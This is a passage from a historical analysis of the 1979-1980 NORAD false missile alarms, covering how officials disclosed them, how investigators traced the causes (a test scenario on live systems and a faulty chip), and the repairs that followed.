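News of the 9 November alarm leaked within two days. Pentagon officials told reporters that a NORAD staff member had caused it by loading a training tape into the wrong computer. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because the simulated attack came from software being tested on the 427M computers and reached the live displays in a way that remains unexplained. In his March 1980 letter, Hartinger wrote that tests had failed to reproduce the precise failure, and he left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both. The first public explanation was therefore more definite than anything the investigators could establish in four months.

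The story of the wrong tape continued to circulate after the investigation. Gates repeated it in his memoirs, and UPI (2019) reported for the fortieth anniversary that a lieutenant colonel had "accidentally punched a war games tape" into the warning system. The same article mentioned that NORAD's commander had been unable to replicate the failure, but did not point out that this undermined the story.

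The press also received a questionable account of how high the alert had gone. According to the National Security Archive, sources told the *New York Times* that the warning had not been urgent enough to notify top government or military officials. The archive considers this misleading because Brzezinski was phoned that night. If the call belongs to June 1980, as Odom's notes suggest, that objection fails. Carter's complaint that he should have been told immediately also shows that he was not told at the time. But the sources still played down the event. The Pentagon had convened the second-highest level of conference, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him. Some of these details did not become public for months.

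Brown was more candid with Carter than he wanted the government to be with outsiders. In the memo that Odom forwarded, he admitted to "several errors in the system", listed the launches of the fighters and the airborne command post among his concerns, and said that the procedures for launching such aircraft were under review. He proposed three points for Congress, the press and the allies. The first was that the incident had been "completely contained within the command and control community", an odd description given that ten fighters had taken off. The other two were that people had identified the malfunction very quickly and that the system's performance afterwards was reassuring.

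NATO governments received a somewhat better account. The State Department's *Soviets and the False Missile Alert* (1979), a cable of 28 November, explained that part of a recorded test had been transmitted by mistake, and it did not blame an operator. It also said that a few air defense aircraft had taken off "because of an alert prior to that time". According to the National Security Archive, Sagan noted that there was no earlier alert. However, the cable's preceding sentence said the warning took six minutes to dismiss, so the phrase may only have meant that the aircraft took off within those six minutes. The cable also left out the flight of the airborne command post, which is a clearer fault.

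### Brezhnev's protest

On 13 November the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, delivered a message from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, which Vance (1979), the secretary of state, passed to Carter the same day. Brezhnev was relying on reports that nobody had told the president or the secretary of defense about the incident. That detail was meant to reassure Americans, but it alarmed him. He wrote that if this was true, the world could be "on the brink of a precipice" without American leaders knowing it. He asked for such errors to be excluded completely, "not 99, but all 100 per cent". No warning system could meet that standard, and the following June Brown told Carter to expect more false alarms.

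The White House treated the message mainly as a political move. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom told Brzezinski that it was the start of a propaganda campaign. NATO was to decide in December whether to deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe, and the Soviet news agency TASS had just published the same complaints. Odom wanted a sharp reply, partly because he feared that the Soviets would otherwise win public support in the United States and Europe for "a major investigation". This is the clearest evidence that an official saw outside scrutiny of the alarm as a danger, though Odom seems to have been protecting the missile decision more than NORAD's reputation.

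Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet policy, disagreed in a memo of 16 November, published by the National Security Archive. He wrote that false alerts of this kind were "not a rare occurrence" and that he was disturbed by the complacency about handling them. He asked whether Americans would not be concerned to learn of a similar alarm in the Soviet Union. He also noticed that the procedures did not include telling the secretary of state about an all-out attack. He called the proposed reply "kindergarten stuff" and drafted a milder one, which would have told Brezhnev that his concern was understandable and agreed that there should be no such errors. His draft still said that the incident had shown the safeguards were reliable.

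Someone crossed out Shulman's complaint to Vance, and the National Security Archive could not establish whether Shulman sent it. According to the archive, Vance then accidentally approved a harsh version of the reply and, although he reportedly disliked it, did not want to reopen the matter. A State Department official delivered the reply to the Soviet embassy on 4 December. In it, the United States called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. The Soviets answered that they had written out of "profound and natural concern", not to start a polemic.

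False alarms were recorded and disclosed in a way poorly suited to learning about a danger that the United States and the Soviet Union shared. After the June alarms, reporters asked whether Soviet duty officers might see an American alert on their screens and respond with their own. An unnamed defense official would not rule it out, saying, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

### Faster reporting in June 1980

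The White House learned of the next alarms quickly. By the morning of 5 June, Carter had read a fact sheet about the alarm of 3 June. The fact sheet, which the National Security Archive has published, described how the forces had responded and stated that the cause was still unknown. On 6 June, a White House memo reported an alarm that had occurred that afternoon.

The public also learned of the alarms quickly. The *Washington Post* reported the first on 6 June, and NZPA-Reuter's *Second false 'alert'* carried the Defense Department's account of both on 9 June. Officials said that each alert had lasted three minutes before other information showed it to be false. Officers had needed roughly that long to recognize the error, but SAC had kept its crews on alert much longer on both days.

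Brown again sounded more worried in private. He told Carter he considered the situation "very serious", according to a headline in the National Security Archive's 2020 posting. On 13 June Brown sent Carter some suggested answers to questions about the alarms. One expressed confidence that human safeguards would catch all false alerts, "no matter how they are generated".

Those answers named the alarms of 3 and 6 June but not the one of 28 May, which Brown had described to Carter six days earlier. Hart and Goldwater's public report did not mention it either. When the National Security Archive published Brown's memo in 2012, it called the May event "hitherto unknown". That may overstate the secrecy. The NORAD paper describing the event came from Sagan's files, so at least one scholar could have known about it earlier.

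Officials had an innocent reason to leave out the May alarm, which ended within seconds and set no forces in motion. But it was important evidence, because it showed that trouble had appeared on the displays six days before SAC's crews ran to their aircraft. Disclosing it would naturally have led people to ask why NORAD had not found the fault in time.

### Self-protection or ordinary secrecy?

Sagan's view that the organizations were protecting themselves explains much of this. For example, when Senator Hart visited NORAD after the November alarm, he asked why it had allowed testing on its operational computers. According to the National Security Archive, the briefers told him that NORAD had asked for a separate test computer and been refused the money. But they later reported to the Pentagon that they had avoided discussing the connection between the 427M system and the military's worldwide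 command network. The report's recipients included the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had helped impose the network's standard computers on NORAD over its protests. The briefers may have avoided the subject for security reasons, but candor about it could also have offended their superiors.

Outsiders soon published a great deal about the false alarms, which is evidence against a cover-up. The chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee requested an investigation on 20 June 1980, and Senators Hart and Goldwater finished their report on 9 October, with a classified version for the committee and a public one. The public version explained the faulty chip and the design of the filler message, criticized the division of responsibility among several Air Force commands, and warned that false alarms would happen again. It also revealed the gap in NORAD's records and included the radar alarm of 3 October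 1979 in its list of conferences. A command determined to hide its weaknesses would probably not have given all this information to two senators who planned to publish it.

Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) released their own report on 20 May 1981, within a year of the June alarms. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) stated that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", which was much stronger than anything the senators had written. It came out on the second day of hearings by the House Committee on Government Operations, whose 440-page record was published as *Failures of the North American Aerospace Defense Command's (NORAD) attack warning system* (1981). The auditors had also publicly criticized the 427M system in September 1978, before any of the alarms, but a further report in March 1980 was secret.

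Their account correctly listed the Mount Hebo radar as the cause of the October 1979 alarm, but on the next page it wrongly listed the same radar as the cause of the March 1980 alarm. Because the committee had asked the GAO not to seek official comments, the Pentagon had less opportunity to soften the findings or correct such errors.

Some secrecy was also justified, because an attacker would have wanted to know how quickly the sensors detected a launch and what made officers distrust a reading. Hart and Goldwater gave a figure for the flight time of an intercontinental missile, but wrote only that the flight time of a submarine-launched missile "could be short", perhaps because the exact figure was classified.

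This defense is weaker for the papers that stayed closed for decades. Odom's remark about a major investigation would have been little help to an attacker, but the Office of the Historian (2024) did not publish it until more than 44 years after he wrote it. Brown's explanation of the November alarm was due for review in 1999, but officials did not clear it until 2013. NORAD's review board finished its report in February 1980, and the National Security Archive was still trying to get it declassified in 2012. These delays prevented outsiders for years from comparing the public assurances with the private doubts, though they do not prove a cover-up, because slow declassification is normal for White House and military papers.

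The documents indicate that officials told their superiors most of what they knew but gave the public a more comforting version, which falls short of a general cover-up. Congress then extracted much of the rest. But it began its June investigation only after newspapers had reported the alarms, which fits Sagan's expectation that organizations disclose what is too visible to hide. The radar alarm of October 1979 is a partial exception, because it was disclosed through a count of conferences. That count did not reveal the 28 May alarm, because it had not led to a conference.

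### Confidential reporting in aviation

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, the program that Perrow praised, addresses the fear of blame. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone and removes names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. This waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. Many of the thousands of reports that arrive each year describe slips that no one else would have known about. Because reporting is voluntary, the totals do not show how often such slips happen.

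Immunity is the part of the aviation program that a secret command could copy most easily, since its commander can promise not to punish honest mistakes. But that promise may not be enough if it comes from the body that punishes people. The Federal Aviation Administration began the aviation program in 1975 on nonpunitive terms, and NASA took over the reports in 1976 because people in aviation were wary of sending them to their regulator. The command would need a similar outside body to receive reports, with security clearances and no authority over careers. Suitable outsiders existed, such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, which in 1980 was already studying how NORAD's operators worked with the 427M system.

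Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly every day, but only a few people work a shift in a command post, so colleagues could often guess who had written a report. The command could still circulate reports among NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon, which would have helped with errors that appeared only on other commands' screens. But outsiders could not search the reports for patterns, as airlines, manufacturers and researchers can with aviation reports.

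Confidential reporting would also have added little in June 1980, when the fault was in a chip. An automatic log of outgoing messages would have been more useful. But human error may have contributed to the November 1979 alarm, and the investigators never found out whether it did. Two days after that alarm, newspapers carried the Pentagon's story that a NORAD staff member had loaded the wrong tape, which gave anyone who had made such an error a reason to keep quiet. A guarantee of immunity might have persuaded that person to explain what had happened.

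## How the causes were found and explained

### November 1979

NORAD's investigators knew what had appeared on the live displays on 9 November 1979 but never established how it got there. Brown's memo to Carter, which Odom forwarded, gave the official cause as the "inadvertent introduction" of a test attack scenario into the display system. That phrase could equally describe an operator's carelessness or a machine malfunction.

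Hartinger's March 1980 letter, which the National Security Archive published, identifies the machine involved as the Message Generator Recorder. The review board delayed its report for one last test on 14 February, but that test did not reproduce the failure either.

Other officials soon wrote as if the cause of the November alarm were known. In his Department of Defense memo of 7 June 1980, Brown told Carter that the latest alarms differed from November's because they "cannot be traced to improper test procedures". The GAO also attributed the November alarm to faulty procedure. Neither mentioned a test that had ruled out a computer fault. The cause matters because the new ban on connecting the test computer without notice would stop a careless operator, but not a recorder that could send test data to the live displays by itself.

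The November alarm, which Brown called "a freak incident", was not the only time that test data passed for real data. A memo about tests of the 427M system, also published by the National Security Archive, describes an operator's error at Buckley that left a switch wrongly set at a satellite ground station in Australia. The station then transmitted test data as real data. The test team recognized the error, and the duty officers went no further than a Missile Display Conference. The memo still concludes that the test procedures "preclude any false alert".

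### The faulty chip

The June alarms were easier to trace because the error recurred and NORAD had recordings of the data. NORAD's own screens had stayed clear, so the error had probably entered after the main computers finished analyzing the sensor data. The next device was the communications multiplexer, which turned the results into messages for the other command posts. Each of its two channels had a minicomputer, and by 7 June Brown could tell Carter that the alarms of 28 May, 3 June and 6 June had all come from the one on channel B.

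Finding the faulty part inside the multiplexer was harder. A task force of outside computer experts reviewed NORAD's system on 11 and 12 June, and Assistant Secretary of Defense Gerald Dinneen reported on the review to Brown two days later. According to the National Security Archive, the experts considered one integrated circuit the most likely cause but were not completely certain. Within days Dinneen briefed the press on the failure of a 46-cent chip, and on 18 June the *New York Times* ran the headline "Missile Alerts Traced to 46¢ Item".

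The chip was a type 74175, a standard part that stores four bits, enough for one decimal digit. In binary, 0 is 0000 and 2 is 0010, so a single bit wrongly switched on would turn a 0 into a 2. If this happened at random places in a row of zeros, it would produce counts such as 2, 200, 2,000 and 2,020, all of which appeared on the displays.

A fault in the single bit that turns 0 (0000) into 2 (0010) would not produce the 9,000 missiles that Fort Ritchie's display showed on 28 May, or the 6 that the Pentagon's showed on 6 June, because 9 is 1001 and 6 is 0110. Brown listed both figures in the same memo in which he blamed random 2s, but did not explain the mismatch. The fault may sometimes have changed other bits as well. Hart and Goldwater described only stray 2s and mentioned neither figure.

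Engineers then tried to find out why the chip had failed. They had noticed silver tarnish on its pins that might have caused an intermittent fault. Texas Instruments, a laboratory in Boulder, Air Force Academy chemists, and Ford Aerospace working with NORAD engineers each examined the tarnish. According to Hart and Goldwater, all of them concluded that it had played no part. Ford Aerospace still named the chip as the cause of the alarms. Meanwhile, an audit of more than 400 circuits found wiring errors, and another group rewired the power distribution for part of the communications equipment. Nobody blamed these defects for the alarms, but bad wiring and unstable power can also cause intermittent errors.

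On 12 July Brown reported to Carter that NORAD had tested the suspect chip and could not make it fail again. The National Security Archive notes that Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside the sentence. NORAD had reproduced the error on 6 June by running the whole system in its earlier configuration, which showed that the fault lay somewhere in that configuration but not that this chip was responsible. In August Brown wrote in another memo to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980), that the evidence had "all but convinced" the investigators, though the physical cause of the spurious signals was "still unknown".

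Accounts of the failure soon omitted these doubts. A Pacific Command history for 1980, published by the National Security Archive, gives the cause as a circuit that "simply wore out". A worn-out chip would normally keep failing, but engineers could not make this one fail. The chip is still the best explanation available, but no laboratory demonstrated the failure, so the explanation rests on ruling out other causes and on the pattern of 2s.

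### The design of the message

Even a complete account of the chip would explain only why some zeros became 2s. The 2s looked like Soviet missiles because NORAD's filler message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. This format let each filler message test the same circuits that a warning would use, but it also meant that changing one digit was enough to turn a line test into a report of an attack. If the filler message had contained no spaces for missile counts, the same fault would have garbled a test message, and someone would have called a technician.

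Brown's August memo went further into the design than his earlier ones. He listed three contributors to the June alarms:

- A circuit board failed.
- The computer programs could not detect enough errors to stop spurious data from going out.
- NORAD's staff had no means of seeing what they were sending.

Had anyone corrected even one of these before 3 June, he wrote, the alarms either would not have happened or would have ended sooner.

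Brown called the error checking "totally inadequate". The system used simple checks, but it removed and restored them as a message passed from one element to the next, so they could miss errors that occurred while they were absent. NORAD had since made the checks continuous, but Brown warned that they still could not catch several errors at once. If the 427M system were running that day and the same fault recurred, he thought false messages would very probably reach the other posts again.

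The memo also shows that replacing the one chip would have achieved little. The 427M system contained 552 circuit boards similar to the one that failed, all of commercial rather than military quality, and Brown considered them the system's main remaining vulnerability. He did not list the format of the filler message as a contributing factor, although the Pentagon had already acknowledged "faulty message design", according to the National Security Archive.

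### The management of the 427M program

The GAO's criticism of the 427M program, which began in 1978, concerned two main faults.

One cause was the choice of computers. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff decided that NORAD should use the standard machines of the Worldwide Military Command and Control System, the network that linked the major commands. NORAD protested, with good reason. The standard system was not designed for real-time work, in which a computer processes data as they arrive. NORAD had to postpone 49 missile warning requirements indefinitely because it lacked computing capacity. Making the standard software work in real time also cost almost $3 million a year, nearly a quarter of what NORAD spent on software.

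The other fault was divided control. Eight contractors worked on the program under four Air Force contract offices, only one of which was at NORAD. NORAD's commander asked three times for the program's managers to move from Massachusetts to Colorado. They moved in 1975, but the people who controlled the contracts stayed behind. In 1977 an Air Force review group recommended a single contracting manager, but the Electronic Systems Division, which ran the program from Massachusetts, rejected the idea. The same year NORAD signed a contract with Ford Aerospace that in effect duplicated one the division already had with the company.

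The 427M system was due to reach initial operation in 1976, but by 1981 that date had slipped to November 1981. The Air Force's inspector general put the cost overrun at $80 million to $100 million and counted the system as one of only two failures among nine acquisition programs.

The GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981) summarizes testimony in which the auditors told Congress that the Air Force had taken no effective action on their recommendations, that it had accepted a deficient system in September 1979, and that several significant warning failures had occurred since then. In their written report, the auditors treated the false alarms as a separate problem and attributed them to procedural errors and insufficient software checks on outgoing messages, though a listener to the testimony could easily have concluded that bad management had caused them.

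The GAO's written report answered a fairly narrow question. Hart and Goldwater had complained that the military had to buy warning computers under the same rules as payroll computers, and they wanted an exemption. The rules came from the Brooks Act of 1965, named after Representative Jack Brooks, who chaired the committee that asked the GAO whether the law was to blame. The GAO found that NORAD's program had taken 34 months to award its contract, which was normal, and that the delay came afterwards. This finding is a good defense of the law, but it does not show that the Air Force's management of the program had no bearing on the alarms.

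Hart and Goldwater also examined management. Strategic Air Command maintained the sensors, a second command ran the communications, a third developed new equipment, and NORAD's American component kept only the command post and the interpretation of the data. The senators traced this arrangement to a decade of cuts in air defense and to pressure, much of it from Congress, to shrink headquarters staffs. They called the arrangement one of the more disturbing things they had found, but saw no evidence that it had contributed to the June alarms.

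The official accounts of the June alarms therefore reached different levels:

| Account | Part | Design | Management |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Department of Defense, 7 June 1980 | Blamed a minicomputer | Explained why NORAD's screens stayed clear, without calling it a cause | Not discussed |
| Department of Defense, August 1980 | Blamed a circuit, mechanism unknown | Blamed weak error checks and the lack of monitoring | Not discussed |
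| Hart and Goldwater, October 1980 | Named a chip as the cause | Described the flaws when listing the repairs | Criticized, but not linked to the alarms |
| GAO, May 1981 | Mentioned a faulty component | Blamed insufficient software checks | Blamed for delays and inadequate computers, but not for the alarms |

None of them named management as a cause of a false alarm, but there are two plausible links between them. The stronger link is to the November false alarm. NORAD had asked for an isolated computer for testing but had not received the money, so it tested on the operational system. A physically separate test system would have kept the simulated attack off the live displays, whatever went wrong in the Message Generator Recorder.

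The link to June is more speculative. The 1977 review group found that attempts to join the separately developed segments into one system had been inadequate. Three years later, Brown discovered that error checks disappeared and reappeared as messages moved between elements. Such gaps are likely when different contractors build the pieces and nobody is clearly in charge of the whole. Overwork among NORAD's programmers is a less convincing explanation, because a contractor had written the communications software.

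### Single-loop and double-loop learning

The organizational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished two ways of correcting an error. In single-loop learning, people change their actions to get the result they wanted but keep the assumptions behind those actions. In double-loop learning, they also question the assumptions.

*Learning From Organizational Experience* (Carroll, Rudolph and Hatakenaka, 2002) illustrates the first kind with an accident at a nuclear power plant. A supervisor sent three men to change light bulbs in a machine shop. One of them climbed onto the roof of a shed inside the building, fell ten feet through a panel and broke several bones. The investigators noticed signs of a local culture of risk-taking, such as a senior worker telling the others they would love the job because it was tight up there. But in their report they attributed the accident to the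 workers and their supervisor not following the safety manual, and most of their recommendations were ways to get people to comply with it.

At NORAD, replacing the chip would have been single-loop learning. The program change after 3 June was also single-loop learning. It was supposed to catch a repeat of the same error but failed to do so three days later. To change the format of the filler message, NORAD had to question its assumption that the best test of a warning line is a message that looks like a warning. In his August memo, Brown questioned the Cheyenne Mountain crew's belief that the other posts were seeing the same data, which he called "an erroneous assumption".

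Explaining a failure as a design flaw does not always lead to double-loop learning. Adding a stronger error check corrects the flaw without questioning the assumptions about the message. The more uncomfortable assumptions were that one standard computer could serve every command and that bombers had to respond to any indication of attack, however unlikely. The GAO challenged the first, but only to explain the program's delays and poor performance.

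Carroll and colleagues found that even the best nuclear plants had trouble looking beyond faulty equipment, human error and inadequate procedures. Their fairly innocent explanation is that managers want concrete solutions, and that investigators avoid deeper causes because they have no ready-made remedies and no way to tell whether a remedy has worked. This probably explains some of what happened at NORAD, where engineers could test a new message format within weeks but nobody could test a different command structure.

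In 1978 the GAO proposed a simple remedy for the problems with the standard computers, which was to exempt NORAD from using them. By May 1981 NORAD's commander was still waiting for that exemption from the Joint Chiefs, who had helped to impose the computers. Sagan's argument about the interests of organizations fits this delay better than a shortage of ideas does.

### Why a near miss can look like a success

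Officials described both the November and the June alarms as evidence that the warning system was sound. After November, Brown wrote that "the systems worked as designed", and Brzezinski told Carter in a cover note that the system "has been vindicated". Senators Hart and Goldwater wrote of the June alarms that "in a real sense the total system worked properly", because people had correctly judged the false data and prevented any irrevocable reaction. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report Debunking the Claim that False Warnings*, the defense consultant Peter Huessy later used the senators' findings to dispute the claim that the alarms nearly led to war. He was defending land-based missiles against the charge that they are on a hair trigger.

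Psychological research gives a reason to be wary of such verdicts. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued that organizations learn more easily from obvious failures than from near misses, because managers judge a near miss to be a success and then feel safer. They distinguished this feeling from the calculated probability of failure, since a manager can know the correct probability and still feel safer.

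To test the idea, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups in one of their experiments the same data on past failures. Only one of the groups then read a final paragraph about near misses, so any difference between the groups' choices would come from that paragraph.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, set out to explain when a near miss leads to complacency and when it leads to action, using hazards such as a hurricane and a storm threatening an oil rig. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quoted their main result that people who interpret near misses as disasters that did not occur underestimate later dangers and make riskier decisions. This is not an independent replication of the 2008 paper, because two of the three researchers wrote both.

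Brown's memos fit this account quite well. He found the November alarm reassuring, with some reservations, and the system went on sending filler messages in the format of an attack warning. He read the June alarms as a sign of serious trouble, and within weeks he had experts examining the whole computer system. Nuclear forces had suffered no harm either time. But three alarms in ten days would worry anyone more than a single alarm would, so the memos do not isolate the effect the psychologists were studying.

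Four false alarms without a disaster were also weak evidence of safety. Even if one such alarm in ten led to disaster, a risk no government would knowingly accept, four alarms would all end safely about 66 percent of the time (0.9^4).

### The case for human judgment

Defenders of the system can reply that the officers' judgment, rather than chance, prevented harm. All four times, officers compared the displays with the sensor readings and rejected what the displays showed. Tinsley and colleagues studied only good outcomes that depended on chance and excluded last-minute rescues by people. If the officers' judgment did prevent harm, the June alarms were successful tests of a safeguard, and it was reasonable to gain some confidence from them.

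The other safeguards strengthen this reply. Hart and Goldwater pointed out that starting a bomber's engines does not send it to attack, and that senior civilian and military leaders controlled the many steps in between. On 13 June Brown told Carter that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information. The senators still warned of further false alarms and asked for changes in management and procurement.

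Brown's claim was still too strong. The outside experts he consulted wrote more carefully that the events of 3 and 6 June "by themselves could not have led to an improper use of nuclear weapons". According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan objected that if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis, officers might have been jumpier and launched the bombers, or worse. A coincidence with a test was quite possible, since Brown himself told Carter that Soviet test launches regularly led to conferences of duty officers, and that a few lasted long enough for SAC to take precautions.

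The officers' judgment also depended on which equipment failed. In June they had correct sensor readings because the fault was downstream of the sensors. They had less evidence to judge by when a sensor itself was wrong, as in the Mount Hebo alarm of October 1979.

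## What was repaired, and whether false alarms became rarer

After the false alarms, NORAD replaced a chip and made much broader changes to its warning system. By May 1981 it had moved software testing out of Cheyenne Mountain, redesigned the filler message, added checks on outgoing data and required its commander's approval before any warning went out. SAC had also changed its rule for sending crews to their bombers. The GAO concluded that NORAD's changes should prevent alarms like those of November 1979 and June 1980.

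These repairs are the main evidence that the military learned. That evidence is stronger if the same repairs would prevent many other failures, and if false alarms became rarer afterwards.

### A separate place for testing

After the November alarm, NORAD at first relied on procedures, such as the ban on connecting the test computer without notice. The off-site test facility replaced them with a physical barrier. The facility, in Colorado Springs, cost $16 million and duplicated the 427M system, using computers leased from Honeywell and some equipment bought from Ford Aerospace. Hart and Goldwater described it as electrically and physically separate from Cheyenne Mountain. Neither an operator's mistake nor a malfunctioning recorder could send a simulated attack from there to the live displays. This was an advantage because the investigators never found out which of the two had caused the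 November alarm.

The alarms also made money and approvals easier to get. NORAD had previously been refused a separate test computer, but this time the approvals took less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18. NORAD still depended on procedures until the test facility began limited operation on 29 September 1980, more than ten months after the November alarm.

The facility could not keep every testing problem away from the live system. Any error that the tests missed would still reach the 427M computers when programmers installed the finished software. Test data could also come from elsewhere, as when a wrongly set switch at a satellite ground station in Australia sent it to NORAD as real data. A separate computer in Colorado would not have prevented that.

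### Catching errors in messages

The June 1980 fault changed messages after the main computers had analyzed the sensor data, so NORAD added several protections at that stage. One was a cyclic redundancy check, which the engineering firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman helped design and verify.

NORAD needed a stronger check than a simple parity bit, which the sender adds to each group of bits so that the number of 1s is always even. A fault that turns a 0 into a 2 adds a single 1, so the receiver finds an odd number and rejects the group. But 6 and 9 each contain two 1s in binary, so a fault that turned a 0 into either digit would pass the check. A parity bit on each digit would therefore have caught the stray 2s but might have missed the counts of 6 and 9,000 that also appeared on the displays.

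A cyclic redundancy check treats the whole message as one long number. The sender divides it by a fixed number and attaches the remainder, and the receiver repeats the division. Suppose the divisor is 97 and the message is a missile count of 0000, which leaves a remainder of 0. If a fault changes the count to 2020, the receiver gets a remainder of 80 and rejects the message. The receiver would accept a wrong count only if it were a multiple of 97, and changing any of the four 0s to 2s never produces one. Real systems do the division in binary and use a divisor chosen to catch the errors that communication equipment usually makes.

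Borning (1987) wrote in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* that the filler messages had previously lacked any of the standard schemes for detecting errors. This is probably a little too strong, because Brown's August memo described simple checks that disappeared partway through the system.

The new check detects only changes made after the sender has calculated the remainder. If the main computer wrongly counts 200 missiles, it attaches the correct remainder for 200 and every receiver accepts the message. The simulated attack of November 1979 would also have passed the check. NORAD also added programs that traced each message through its preparation and compared the outgoing message with the incoming data. These could catch errors introduced before the remainder was calculated, but not errors already in the data from the main computer.

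The new format for the filler message was a better repair than either check, because it removed the hazard. NORAD replaced the blank attack warnings with standard communications test messages, which reported the condition of the lines and had no space for a number of missiles. If any part of the system now garbled a filler message, the other command posts would see a bad line test. Perrow and Leveson recommended simplifications of this kind, and the high reliability researchers would have expected a good organization to find one.

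A fault could still corrupt a genuine message, for example by changing the count while NORAD was reporting a Soviet test launch. In October 1980 NORAD was still working with SAC, the Joint Chiefs and the Pentagon's command center on how to restructure the warning messages.

### Giving people more to check

When SAC telephoned on 3 June, NORAD's staff correctly replied that they had no indication of a launch, but this did not explain SAC's display. NORAD then installed a display of its outgoing messages and put monitors on the critical lines to sound an alarm whenever a real warning message went out. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Brown's July memo to Carter also mentioned special alarms for arriving messages, so that officers could check how reliable the messages were.

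With this equipment, NORAD's staff could have told SAC almost immediately that the false count was coming from Cheyenne Mountain. The display would have shortened the alarm but not prevented it. It would have been less useful in November 1979, when NORAD's own screens showed the same false attack as everyone else's.

The GAO reported that NORAD's commander now released all outgoing warning messages. In November the computers had forwarded the simulated attack automatically, whereas now a person had to release such a message. The change offered less protection against a fault like the one in June, which arose in the equipment that sent the messages. Such a fault could produce a warning that nobody had released, and the staff would then depend on the monitors to notice it. The commander could also be wrong, as NORAD had been about the Mount Hebo radar in October 1979.

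SAC's change went further than any of NORAD's. SAC had instructed its duty officer to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of an attack. Hart and Goldwater reported that "under most conditions" the officer now had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. Brown had defended the old rule to Carter in June, but by October SAC had decided that it could usually spare the time to compare. This was double-loop learning in Argyris and Schön's sense, because SAC changed an assumption about how it had to respond instead of only trying to get better data.

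On 3 June the new instruction would probably have kept the crews in their quarters. The duty officer could have checked the first false count, of submarine-launched missiles, against SAC's direct satellite and PAVE PAWS data. SAC had no direct BMEWS data to check the later count against, but the satellites should have detected any real launches, and they had detected none.

The comparison would be much less useful if a satellite or a PAVE PAWS radar produced the false signal, because NORAD's analysis and the direct feed would agree on the same bad data. An officer would need a second sensor to discover the error. The senators also called the change interim and did not explain which conditions it excluded. If it lapsed in a crisis, SAC would lose the protection when a false alarm was most dangerous.

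### Reactions in November and June

NORAD launched ten fighters in November 1979 but none in June 1980, which the National Security Archive sees as a sign of learning. According to NORAD's talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, nobody notified the crews of its alert aircraft on 3 June.

A simpler explanation is that the people who could launch the fighters saw no missiles in June. NORAD's own screens showed a mass attack in November but stayed clear in June, so those people might have kept the aircraft on the ground even if they had learned nothing.

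The National Emergency Airborne Command Post allows a slightly better comparison, because the Pentagon's displays showed missiles on all three occasions. The aircraft took off in November, taxied into position but stopped on 3 June, and, according to the White House memo of 6 June, did not move that day. SAC's response did not decline in the same way. Its bomber crews started their engines on both days in June, although Brown's memo to Carter described no such response in November.

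Between 3 and 6 June, the command posts became better at containing the fault, although they could not yet prevent it. This improvement is easier to credit to learning because the fault and the equipment were the same both times. After the first alarm, SAC, NORAD and the Pentagon set up a continuous telephone conference, which probably helps explain why NORAD could reject the second set of false counts so quickly. After the second alarm, NORAD also switched from the suspect configuration to its backup computer.

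### Sagan's reply

Sagan objects that the repairs fixed the last failure but left the deeper problem in place. According to the National Security Archive, he considered the false warnings symptoms of "more serious problems" in the design of parts of the command system, which officials avoided addressing by blaming a cheap chip or a wrongly inserted tape.

The events between the November 1979 and June 1980 alarms fit the pattern that Sagan and Perrow would expect. On 14 March 1980 Hartinger assured the Air Force chief of staff that "stringent safeguards" would preclude a repetition. In June, false missiles appeared at the SAC and Fort Ritchie command posts. Hartinger was strictly right, because no test data had reached the live displays again, but the June alarm came from a different fault, on which his safeguards had no effect.

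The objection is weaker against the repairs made after June. The new filler format, the outgoing display and SAC's comparison would all work against many faults besides a bad chip. NORAD also planned changes unrelated to the chip, including an automatic switch to a second computer if the main one failed and a bypass around a 20-year-old message-routing device. The GAO found that NORAD planned to replace the whole 427M system by 1988. However, the computers still had no uninterruptible power supply, although the auditors had asked for better power in earlier reports, and NORAD's commander had only just requested money to begin the work.

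Even so, these repairs addressed only some of the ways a Threat Assessment Conference could begin. The table below compares the repairs with the five conferences between June 1978 and June 1980 whose causes are known from Odom and from Hart and Goldwater.

| Conference | What caused it | What the later changes would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 June 1978 | A computer mistake in the PARCS radar system | Leave the mistake in place, but have SAC compare the result with satellite data |
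| 3 October 1979 | The Mount Hebo radar mistook a rocket body for a missile | Remove this radar, which PAVE PAWS replaced, but not the possibility of a similar error |
| 9 November 1979 | Test data on the live system | Prevent it by moving tests off-site |
| 15 March 1980 | Real Soviet missiles on an unusual path | Nothing, since the sensors were right |
| 3 June 1980 | A fault in the communications equipment | Prevent it through the new filler format |

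The conference of June 1978 was the third that year, so there were at least seven in two and a half years. The repairs clearly addressed the causes of two of them, test data and filler messages, but did not fix the causes of false alarms from radars. The GAO similarly wrote that the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 were preventable, but that sensors could again report launches in error because no system can cover every exception.

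### What the conference counts measure

The largest set of conference counts is nearly useless for checking whether false alarms became rarer. Routine Missile Display Conferences rose from about four a day in 1979 to about twelve a day in the first half of 1980. In those six months, the command posts also held almost as many conferences about possible threats as in all of 1979.

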